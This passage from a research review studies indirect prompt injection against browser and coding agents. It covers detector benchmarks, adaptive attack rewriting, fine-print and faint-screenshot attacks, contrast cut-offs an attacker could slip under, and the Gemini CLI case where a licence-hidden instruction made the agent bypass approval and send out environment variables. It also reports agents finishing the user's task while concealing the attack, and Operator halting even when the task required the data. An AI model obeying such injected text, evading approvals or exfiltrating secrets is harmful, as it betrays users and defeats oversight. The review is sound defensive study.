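| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 93.26 | 7.40% |

On HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer harmless pages but caught only about 80% of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages, including 18% of the clean HTML pages.

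False alarms matter more in deployment than in this test, because far fewer than half of real pages contain attacks. At the survey's rate of eight affected pages in a million, a detector with GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate would raise more than 140,000 false alarms for every eight real cases. The pages the agent reads may have a higher rate of injections, but probably not high enough to change this conclusion.

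BrowseSafe-Guard does much better, and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Part of its lead may come from how the team made the pages. Pairing attacked and clean pages prevents a detector from relying on differences in topic or layout. But on the live pages a language model rewrote everything except the injection, so a detector trained on these pairs could learn to spot the one passage that model didn't write. Models not trained on the benchmark can't have learned this shortcut, and Chen and colleagues report no test on unaltered live pages that would rule out BrowseSafe-Guard's having learned it.

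Detectors also miss different attacks in different views. Although each injection was supposed to be present in every view, detectors caught 14 to 16 percentage points fewer attacks in Markdown for three of the less explicit types: role manipulation, preference overrides and what the benchmark calls tool-availability lures. For attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, the drop was 4 points. The markup apparently helps a detector when the words alone are ambiguous, but an agent that reads extracted text or Markdown no longer has most of it. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted, though false alarms would presumably add up too.

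Results vary even more on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 fell only slightly, from 83.2 in its best text view to 78.7, but it flagged 28% of harmless pages. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.4 to 37.5, and it caught only about a quarter of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's image version scored 93.3. Apart from that detector, the team tested only four small or mid-sized models on screenshots, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do.

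### Models that follow what they can recognise

A model that recognises an injection when asked to look for one may still obey it during a task. Chen and colleagues compared how 15 models classified the Markdown version of a page with how the same models behaved as agents on that page. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and Fable 5.1 on 12.7%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each did so on less than 2% of pages.

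These rates do not measure how often an attacker would have achieved their goal. The judge model counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a tone or answer format that only the injection had asked for. The agents also had instructions not to pause for confirmation. In a stricter test on 1,024 tasks, which counted only attacks that met their full goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2% of cases.

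The argument for removing only hidden text relies on a person to notice what is visible. An agent is a poor substitute, because it may be able to recognise an attack but fail to do so while it works on something else. A separate check before the agent reads the page would use that ability, but it would also produce the false alarms described above.

### Injections revised until they work

Chen and colleagues used the 1,024-task test as the starting point for an experiment on adaptive attacks. They placed each of seven agents in a sandbox with files, messages and invented private data, and defined a successful attack in advance. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, a program identified which part of the attacker's goal was unmet, one model analysed why, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but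 not the user's task or the rest of the page. Each case allowed up to 64 attempts.

| Target agent | Original injection succeeds | Succeeds within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change files, messages or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
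| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The low rates in the first column are therefore weak evidence of how these agents would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. The tests may also understate the risk, because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. *WARP*, a benchmark built to look more like real use, found that frontier models systematically tell injection tests from deployment. Its attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time across six models, compared with 22.3% and 27.0% on two older benchmarks, but WARP also adapts its attacks, which would itself raise the rate.

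An outside attacker would have a harder job than the rewriting model because they can't read a stranger's session to see why an attempt failed, though they can practise by running the same product on their own pages. The most serious goals, those that change something in the user's account, were also much harder to achieve against the two strongest targets. The team did not run the adaptive attack against GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

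The target agents read the page as Markdown, so an attacker could reach them without hidden styling. But Chen and colleagues neither limited how conspicuous the revised text could be nor showed it to people, so some of the successful injections might have looked bizarre to a human visitor.

The team then used BrowseSafe-Guard to screen pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, replacing any page the detector flagged with a notice. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but it mostly just delayed the success of revised ones. After eight attempts the attack had succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 79% without the detector, and after 64 attempts on 84% compared with 94%. In 848 of the 862 successful cases, the revised injection had got past the detector. The detector also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to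 91.2%.

Among the attacks on the protected agent that changed something in the sandbox, 194 succeeded, and in 182 of those the agent also finished the user's task. In those cases, a user would get the answer they had asked for and would have little reason to read the page.

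## An experiment with fine print, and whether people noticed it

Few people read privacy policies, so they are a convenient place to put an instruction in full view. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this technique, which it calls fine-print injection, on agents and people. The researchers, a university group separate from the Perplexity team behind BrowseSafe++, wrote long, plausible policies, each with a clause telling the reader to visit another website and enter personal details there. Four of the six agents obeyed on more than half of the pages, and 38 of 39 people accepted the policy. The clause was ordinary text in a pop-up, so a hidden-text filter would have left it in place.

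### The pages

The researchers started from Mind2Web, a set of everyday tasks on real websites, and picked 39 that call for personal data, such as looking up a flight booking. The tasks covered 19 sites for airlines, car rental, housing, job applications, health and government services. The researchers then made six hostile versions of each, 234 pages in all.

| Attack | What the researchers added | What counted as success against an agent |
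|---|---|---|
| Fine-print injection | A privacy-policy pop-up with the clause inside it and a reason for collecting the data | The agent carries out the clause, for example by entering data the task doesn't need |
| Stealing private information | An extra form field, matching the others, for something irrelevant such as a credit score | The agent fills it in |
| Unaligned behaviour | An instruction on the form itself to follow a phishing link | The agent follows it and enters private data |
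| Deceptive defaults | A paid subscription, already switched on | It is still on when the agent submits the form |
| Manipulative friction | Emotional wording that urges the reader to subscribe, and a pop-up that argues with anyone who cancels | The agent switches the subscription on |
| Denial of service | A misleading link that freezes the page for two seconds | The agent clicks it more than twice |

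Only fine-print injection and unaligned behaviour plant an instruction. The other four are deceptive page designs, useful for comparison. For fine-print injection, an attacker must control the site, either by owning it or by breaking in, because someone who can only post a review can't rewrite the privacy policy.

Each agent received a prompt telling it to act as a privacy-conscious assistant, along with the details of a fictional man, including his income, credit score and health insurance number. Five of the agents were general-purpose models running in Browser Use, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a browser. The sixth was Operator, OpenAI's commercial browser agent.

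### How often the attacks worked

| | Fine print | Private information | Unaligned behaviour | Defaults | Friction | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% | 38% | 97% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% | 38% | 87% | 3% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
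| DeepSeek V3 | 72% | 26% | 28% | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| People | 90% | 74% | 38% | 77% | 69% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 39 pages, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of planted instruction is large. Across the six agents, the clause in the policy worked on 55% of pages and the instruction on the form on 19%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to plausibility, since the policy gives a reason for wanting the data, such as identity verification, and the instruction on the form gives none. But the two attacks differ in both position and wording, and the group did not test the same clause, with the same reason, placed openly on the form. The result shows that a justified request inside a policy works well, but not how much the fine print itself contributed.

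Operator's rate was low, but it completed only 49% of the tasks with fine print, compared with 74% to 97% for the others, because it stopped or asked the user whenever it encountered sensitive data, even data the task required.

The agents' figures are also old, since all six systems date from March 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist fixed attacks far better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automatic check reviewed the agent's actions. Without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the injections succeeded in 5.8% of attempts with a similar check and 19% without one. However,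 Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not keep revising them for each target. Such repeated revision made Sonnet 5 far more vulnerable in the Perplexity team's tests.

### Why an agent reads what a person skips

A person can see only a small part of a page sharply at any moment and has to choose where to look. Size, colour and position guide the eye to headings and buttons. Most people have also learned from years of privacy policies that they can click "accept" and carry on.

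An agent doesn't choose whether to read the fine print. The framework passes it the text on the page, and reading the policy takes little computing time. Extracted text doesn't show that the clause was fine print, and a model working from a screenshot can still act on the clause if it can make out the words. Language models weigh words by how they relate to the rest of the text, not by how prominent they would look to a person, so Chen and colleagues are a little loose in describing agents as giving equal weight to everything on the page. A clause about what the user must do to finish the form is closely related to the agent's task.

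The group did not test this explanation by changing the size, position or length of the fine print. They also write that all six agents worked from screenshots without access to the underlying page, which is doubtful because Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 accept only text. Those two must have received the policy as text, and they obeyed it about as often as GPT-4o and Claude, which can read images. Browser Use may have given text to all five of its models, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an agent restricted to screenshots would be as easy to fool.

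### The people who did the same tasks

The 39 participants were U.S. adults recruited through the research platform Prolific and paid $3 each. Each completed six of the tasks, one for every kind of attack, so only one person saw each of the 234 pages. They played the same fictional man as the agents did and had instructions to protect his information as they would their own.

The participants in this experiment did the tasks themselves and did not supervise an agent, so the paper's warning that human oversight offers little protection is an inference from how people behave when they fill in forms. The inference is reasonable, but the paper overstates it in one place by describing the accepted policies as a sign that people trust the output of agents too much, even though the participants saw no such output.

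Accepting the policy is also weak evidence that someone missed the clause, since people accept policies on nearly every site they use, including policies they dislike. On the stricter measure, which also required participants to enter sensitive data that the policy had asked for, the attack succeeded with 35 people, or 90%. Someone who skipped the policy entirely wouldn't know that it asked for anything, so either clicking "accept" led to a form, or many participants read the request and complied because they thought it was legitimate. The logs recorded only what people typed, switched and clicked, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm how closely anyone read. Participants also had little to lose, since the data belonged to a fictional man.

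The paper contradicts itself on one of the comparisons between people and agents. Its table gives a success rate of 77% for deceptive defaults against people, while the text gives 36% and concludes that people are warier of defaults than agents are. Chen and colleagues repeated the 77% in a poster about the study. If that is the right figure, people did about as badly as Operator. (The two figures for friction, 69% and 67%, hardly differ.)

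Before and after each task, participants also rated how willing they would be to hand it to an agent. The ratings did not change significantly for any of the attacks, perhaps because few participants realised they had encountered one.

### Whether anybody was watching

The visibility of injected text protects an agent's user only if somebody is present, sees the text and recognises it as an instruction to the agent. The fine-print experiment guaranteed that somebody was at the page, but in ordinary use agents often read pages when nobody is present.

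Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools before running an experiment. One user described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another would give the agent a prompt, do something else, and come back to look at what it had built. Such habits seem widespread. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, started in a mode that never asks for approval, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about some commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automatic check instead of asking the user.

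*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had approved every action in advance.

Claude Code users who answer approval requests approve 97% of them. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one routine request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same requests,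 and the testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

An approval request also shows the user the action the agent proposes, but seldom the text that prompted it. A careful user may refuse a strange action without seeing the injection, but will approve one that looks normal. Reading the agent's final answer may not help either. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

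### Whether the text reached their eyes

CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children* describes an experiment in which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch told 543 undergraduates that their university was working with a new social network called NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate it before launch. The network was fake, and its terms of service included clauses about sharing users' data with the National Security Agency and employers, and about handing over a first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 93% of the students agreed to the terms, 97% agreed to the privacy policy, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

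The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, enough to read a little over 200 words at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute. Those who declined the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Since about 7% declined but only about 2% spotted the clauses, most of the refusals must have had some other cause. Students who felt overloaded with information tended to read less. The university's apparent backing may have put students at ease, and some may have clicked through because it was an exercise. Even so, the clauses were much stranger than anything an attacker would need to write, and the students were there to evaluate the service.

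A second experiment, by some of the researchers who ran the fine-print study, showed that watching an agent changes where people look. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 short tasks on mock websites, each containing one deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box or a misleading question. Participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator doing them. They could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with Operator's actions.

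Supervised agents avoided more of the traps than people working alone did. The avoidance rate rose for ten of the 16 designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. The largest gains were for pre-selected options, from 33% to 80%, and confusingly worded questions, from 45% to 82%. Operator probably accounts for some of these two gains, because in the group's earlier tests it had stopped to ask the user about both designs. For designs that disguised relevant information, the closest match to fine print, the rate was 20% for people alone and 33% for supervised agents. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen people.

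The participants nevertheless noticed less of the page when supervising the agent than when working alone. They reported no awareness of a deceptive design after 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They looked mainly at whatever the agent had chosen, and one admitted to not seeing the other products at all. They usually avoided traps by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. That can stop an injection whose effect shows on the screen, but it doesn't help with an instruction in a part of the page that the supervisor never looks at. The participants were also paid to watch short recordings, so the experiment was a favourable case for supervision.

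### Seeing the text without recognising it

People may look at a planted instruction and see nothing wrong with it. *SusBench* (2025) added deceptive designs to live websites and afterwards asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 13.8% suspected that the researchers had planted the designs. One participant had noticed many pop-ups and privacy notices but said, "I feel like that's pretty normal in my experience." None of the 15 reviewers in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) flagged any of the instructions planted in the readme files they read.

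The main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues studied a similar failure with code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent while wearing glasses that recorded their gaze. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

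Eye movements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures. Across all tasks, people who fixed the mistake made fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per minute. But the 16 participants who caught one mistake and missed another made more fixations per minute on the task they got right. Time was a much better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The published measures describe eye movement in general, so they can't show whether anyone's gaze rested on the faulty line. A programming error is also easier to miss than a sentence addressed to an AI system. Still, the experiment undercuts the assumption that someone who is present, looking and confident has checked what is in front of them.

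In the largest of these studies, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) watched 303 people work with AI assistants that the researchers had compromised. Each participant did three everyday tasks, such as choosing between job candidates or answering email, and then answered open questions about whether anything had seemed odd. Of those given only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual and 2.7% could describe the attack. The researchers hid some of the planted text, including a note in a CV, so these rates mostly measure whether people notice the effects of an attack. One task came closer to testing visible text, because participants assessed code containing a planted comment. Of the IT professionals, 9.1% noticed something wrong, compared with 13.5% of other users. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the assistant's work and trust the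 process behind it. That is possible, but the groups were small. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people received each kind of warning, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that few people noticed.

### People who do notice

These low rates are averages, and some people do much better. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who relied on their own judgement to question the assistant noticed problems in 19.6% of cases, compared with 14.1% for all participants. Those who found its answers inconsistent with what they expected noticed problems in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the rest. In the eye-tracking study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

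Interruptions also help people notice problems. When Li and colleagues replaced the opening warning with an alert that stopped the work at a suspicious answer, the share who noticed a problem rose from 8.6% to 25%. It reached 40% for a cover letter and 50% for a web search, where checking was easy, but only 15% for travel planning and email. The programmers fixed 12 of the 24 mistakes that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Claude Code's users approve almost every individual action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People evidently can scrutinise an agent's work when they have something meaningful to judge and a reason to stop. But an alert appears only after software has found something suspicious, so it can't make up for a filter that lets visible text through unexamined.

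Relying on visibility makes more sense for site moderators, because their job is to read what strangers post, and a comment that orders AI systems to do something is easy to recognise once someone reads it. Ordinary readers can help by reporting it. Even if only 2% of readers would notice and report such a comment, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred would do so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Visible text may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker on a busy forum, even though almost every individual visitor misses it.

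The independence assumption is optimistic, since readers tend to skip the same passages for the same reasons. Many who notice something odd will not report it, and an agent may read the page before a moderator does. Emails and most shared documents have no moderator, and on a site that the attacker runs, the attacker is responsible for the privacy policy. Counts of injections on live pages can't show how often moderators succeed, because they leave out comments that moderators had already deleted.

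## Faint text in screenshots

In October 2025 Brave disclosed an attack on Perplexity's Comet that used text people could barely see, whereas the clauses in the fine-print experiment were legible to anyone who read that far. The text reached the agent as pixels in a screenshot, so a filter had no page styling to inspect.

### The Comet disclosure

The assistant in the Comet browser lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask a question about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe an attack that Brave built on this feature. The attacker puts instructions in an image on a page, in faint light blue on a yellow background. When a user captures that part of the page, Comet extracts the text and passes it to its language model with the user's question, without marking it as coming from the page. The model then follows the instructions using the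 browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet extracts the text with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of words into text, but they could not confirm this because Comet is not open source.

The attack works only if the user takes a screenshot, so it is narrower than an injection that an agent reads by itself. But it is a hard test of the idea that people notice what they can see, because the user has just chosen that part of the page and is presumably looking at it. Chaikin and Sahib call the text "hard to see" in one place and "imperceptible" in another, so it falls somewhere between inconspicuous and hidden. They describe a demonstration but give neither a success rate nor the exact colours. Brave competes with Perplexity, though its account is specific enough for others to check.

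Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice on 2 October that it would publish, and released the details on 21 October. According to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October. Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry" in a post on 22 October. PPC Land also quotes Perplexity as saying it had fixed the flaw Brave disclosed in August, but gives no similar statement about screenshots.

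Brave's post doesn't record a fix either, so it is unknown whether the attack still works. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, remarked on the day of publication that the post left it unclear whether the attack had been fixed. Comet is still in use, and *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026), published by Engadget on 30 November, covers a dispute about its browsing-history setting. Researchers have continued to find ways to mislead it. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Comet, past their guardrails.

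Perplexity knew about the general problem before the launch. It hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser, and the company's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that extracted private information from a user's Gmail account.

Brave's post also describes an attack on a second browser, Fellou, that a hidden-text filter would not have stopped because the instructions were visible. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions, but as soon as a user asked it to go to a page, it sent the page's visible content to its model, and instructions in that content could override what the user wanted.

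### Why a check of the page's styles misses it

A hidden-text filter gets the size and colour of text from the browser. For an image, the browser can provide only its dimensions, its position and perhaps a description that the page's author wrote, not the size or colour of the words inside it.

To detect faint text in a screenshot, a filter would have to find the words, estimate the colours of the letters and background from the pixels, and calculate the contrast ratio. The faintest words are the hardest for OCR to find, so a filter whose OCR is less sensitive than the agent's model would miss faint text that the agent can read. The colours are also hard to estimate. Browsers blend the edges of letters into the background, so in small type few pixels have the true text colour, and text over a photograph has no single background colour.

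Many services shrink large images before a model reads them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Trail of Bits in which the planted instructions became visible only after the image was shrunk. A filter therefore has to examine the image at the size the model receives. The paper also cites a study that placed small or low-contrast instructions in medical images, which often reach a model as image files without a surrounding web page.

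If the faint words are ordinary page text, the filter can find them, but removing them from the extracted text doesn't remove them from a screenshot. The filter would have to change the page before the browser captures it.

### Choosing a contrast cut-off

Even a filter that measures contrast perfectly needs a cut-off below which it deletes text. Brave's exact colours are unknown, but the standard web colours "lightblue" and "yellow" can stand in for them. Light blue has red, green and blue values of 173, 216 and 230 out of 255, which convert to 0.418, 0.687 and 0.791 of full light. W3C's weights combine these into a luminance of 0.637. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so its luminance is 0.2126 + 0.7152, or 0.928. The contrast ratio, with the usual 0.05 added to each luminance, is 0.978 / 0.687, or about 1.42.

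The table applies three possible cut-offs to this pair and five others.

| Text and background | Contrast ratio | Cut-off 1.5 | Cut-off 3 | Cut-off 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very pale grey (#F0F0F0) on white | 1.14 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Light blue (#ADD8E6) on yellow (#FFFF00) | 1.42 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Pale grey (#CCCCCC) on white | 1.61 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
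| Sky blue (#87CEEB) on yellow (#FFFF00) | 1.62 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Mid grey (#999999) on white | 2.85 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Darker grey (#777777) on white | 4.48 | Kept | Kept | Removed |

A contrast cut-off of 1.5 removes little useful text, but an attacker can get past it by changing light blue to sky blue. With a cut-off of 3, the attacker could use a grey such as #949494, which has a contrast ratio of 3.03 on white and looks like the fine print on many sites. With a cut-off of 4.5, #767676 still passes because its ratio is 4.54. A stricter cut-off forces the attacker to use more legible text, but that helps mainly on sites with moderators or many readers.

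A strict cut-off deletes legitimate text. WebAIM surveys the home pages of a million popular websites every year, and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that 83.9% of them had text below the accessibility thresholds for contrast in the 2026 survey, up from 79.1% a year earlier. A filter with a cut-off of 4.5 would delete text from a somewhat larger share of these pages, because WebAIM applies a lower threshold of 3 to large type. A filter that raised an alarm instead would do so on the same pages, and nearly all the alarms would presumably be false.

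In the previous edition, WebAIM (2025) counted an average of 29.6 pieces of low-contrast text per home page, against 1,257 page elements of all kinds. The filter would therefore leave most of a page intact. But designers often use pale text for things an agent needs, such as hints inside form fields, captions and the conditions attached to a price. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) found that four in ten colour pairings in the raw HTML of 240 leading domains fell short of the thresholds. Neither survey's headline figures show how far below the thresholds the text falls. A cut-off of 3 would delete less text than one of 4.5, and a cut-off of 1.5 much less still, but the amounts are unknown.

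### Small type

A filter also needs a cutoff for type size, and there is less evidence to guide that choice. Deleting text one pixel high is safe, since nobody can read it, and would have caught at least 1,358 of the concealed elements that Khodayari and colleagues found. Deleting everything below 10 or 12 pixels would remove footnotes, legal notices and image credits from ordinary pages. W3C's guidelines set no minimum size that a filter could adopt.

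Separate cut-offs for size and contrast also miss some text that people overlook because it is both small and faint. A filter that deletes text under six pixels high or with a contrast ratio under 1.5 would keep eight-pixel text in pale grey on white, which few visitors would notice.

An attacker can only make text in a screenshot so small, because the agent still has to read it. If a service halves an image's width and height, eight-pixel letters become four pixels high, and the model may not be able to read them. Faint letters of normal size should stay readable better after shrinking, which may be one reason to expect attackers to prefer low contrast to tiny type in screenshots.

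### How agents respond to visible text on screen

Brave showed that an agent can read text that a person would miss, but the benchmarks that measure how often agents obey text in a screenshot have mostly used text that is easy to see. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email inbox, with instructions planted in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. The researchers accept that a person would usually spot these instructions, and assume the user has handed over the task and isn't watching. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded, and their verdicts matched human labels in 95% of cases.

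The table shows how often each of four agents completed the attacker's task. Two were computer-use agents, which worked from screenshots, and two were browser-use agents, which also had the page's HTML.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
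| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The two kinds of agent in the Sonnet 3.7 rows ran on different sets of cases, and Anthropic's computer-use system had extra defences against injection that the open-source browser framework lacked. Cao and colleagues credit those defences with the difference, so the two rows don't show that screenshots protect an agent. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered the rates on some platforms and raised them on others.

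The attacks worked best when the planted request resembled the user's own. On the email pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro began the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Both computer-use agents recognised fewer than 16% of the email attacks. Sonnet 3.5 was far more cautious with the pop-ups on BBC News, perhaps because pop-ups are unusual there.

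Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, a separate group from the BrowseSafe team, removed the obvious wording. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI (November 2026), consists of 360 pages in which a pop-up makes a routine request, for example to sign in again because the session has expired. The button leads to a page or a download that the attacker controls. The button's address is in the page's HTML but not on screen. A hidden-text filter wouldn't remove it, because this is true of every link. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent typed into the fake sign-in page, granted a permission or downloaded the file.

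Without a defence, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, fell for about nine in ten of these pages, whether it worked from screenshots alone or also had a list of the page's buttons and fields. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then tried 11 defences, and let another copy of the model revise each pop-up as many as nine times using feedback from the defence. On average, these attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. The most effective defence against the original pages was SnapGuard, which looks for visual irregularities in screenshots. It cut the attack success rate for the screenshot agent from 92.0% to 24.3%, but revising the pages raised it to 78.3%. By contrast, several of the defences had stopped nearly all of VPI-Bench's openly worded pop-ups.

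The researchers also retrained one detector on their attack pages. It then stopped all the original attacks, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups shown to the screenshot agent and 76.7% of those shown to the other agent. A pop-up asking a user to sign in again is usually genuine, and the screenshot contains little to help a detector identify a fake. Many people would click on the fake too, so these attacks are similar to ordinary phishing.

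### Newer models

VPI-Bench's most recent model is GPT-5, from August 2025. AdaptiveVPI is much newer, but its agents are small: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Its revised pages succeeded against the latter two in 84% to 95% of cases on average. Neither benchmark includes a leading model from 2026. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested commercial models with planted instructions in images and found that even the strongest remained vulnerable. The attack needed a large number of queries to the target, 1,600 for each test case.

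In those tests the image was part of the user's own message. The researchers expect the attack to be weaker when the image is the output of a tool, because developers train models to give tool output less authority. That would help agents that take their own screenshots and label them as tool output. It would not have helped Comet's users, because they supplied the screenshot and Comet passed its text to the model along with their question.

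*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes using images as a defence. Its method, Pictionary, draws untrusted text in black on white and gives the model the picture instead of the text. In tests on ten models, other visual styles could lower attack success further than this plain rendering did. However, Pictionary redraws every extracted word at full contrast, so a faint line that a visitor could barely see becomes as legible to the model as the headline.

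The strongest current models resist fixed injections in text well, and they probably also resist openly worded pop-ups much better than the VPI-Bench figures suggest. They resist less well when attackers can revise their pages, as the Perplexity team's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 showed.

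## Long files and public issues read by coding agents

Much of the text that coding agents read has little or no styling. Someone who asks an agent to install a program or fix a bug points it at a repository, the folder that holds a project's files. The agent reads the readme, which introduces the project and explains how to install it. It often also reads the project's issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post on a site such as GitHub. Attackers can leave text in full view in these places, either in the middle of a document that people rarely finish or in a message that an agent reads before any person does.

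### An instruction inside a software licence

Google released Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, on 25 June 2025. Two days later the security company Tracebit reported a way to make it run an attacker's commands.

Tracebit's demonstration used a repository that contained only a harmless Python script and a readme. The readme consisted of the GNU General Public License, a standard licence for free software, with instructions for the agent inside it. Tracebit chose the licence because an experienced engineer recognises it within a few words and is then very unlikely to read on, while Gemini processes all of it. The current version has more than 5,000 words and takes over 20 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The instructions were plain text like the rest of the readme, so a hidden-text filter would not have removed them.

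When a user asked Gemini CLI about the repository, the agent followed the instructions, bypassed the step where users approve commands, and sent the user's environment variables to a remote server. These variables often contain passwords and access keys. The attack needed only two inputs from the user and left no sign on the screen. Tracebit found the method reliable after some experimentation but gives no success rate.

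Google at first gave the report a fairly low priority, then raised it to the top level on 23 July and released a fix two days later in version 0.1.14. The fixed version shows the user the malicious command and asks for approval, but the model still receives the readme with the instruction in it. Google told Tracebit that the tool's security relies on sandboxing, which means running the agent in a container with limited access to the machine, and that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. However, the tool ran without a sandbox by default. Tracebit could not make the attack work against the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which checked commands more strictly and whose models seemed more resistant.

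### Readme files and the people who review them

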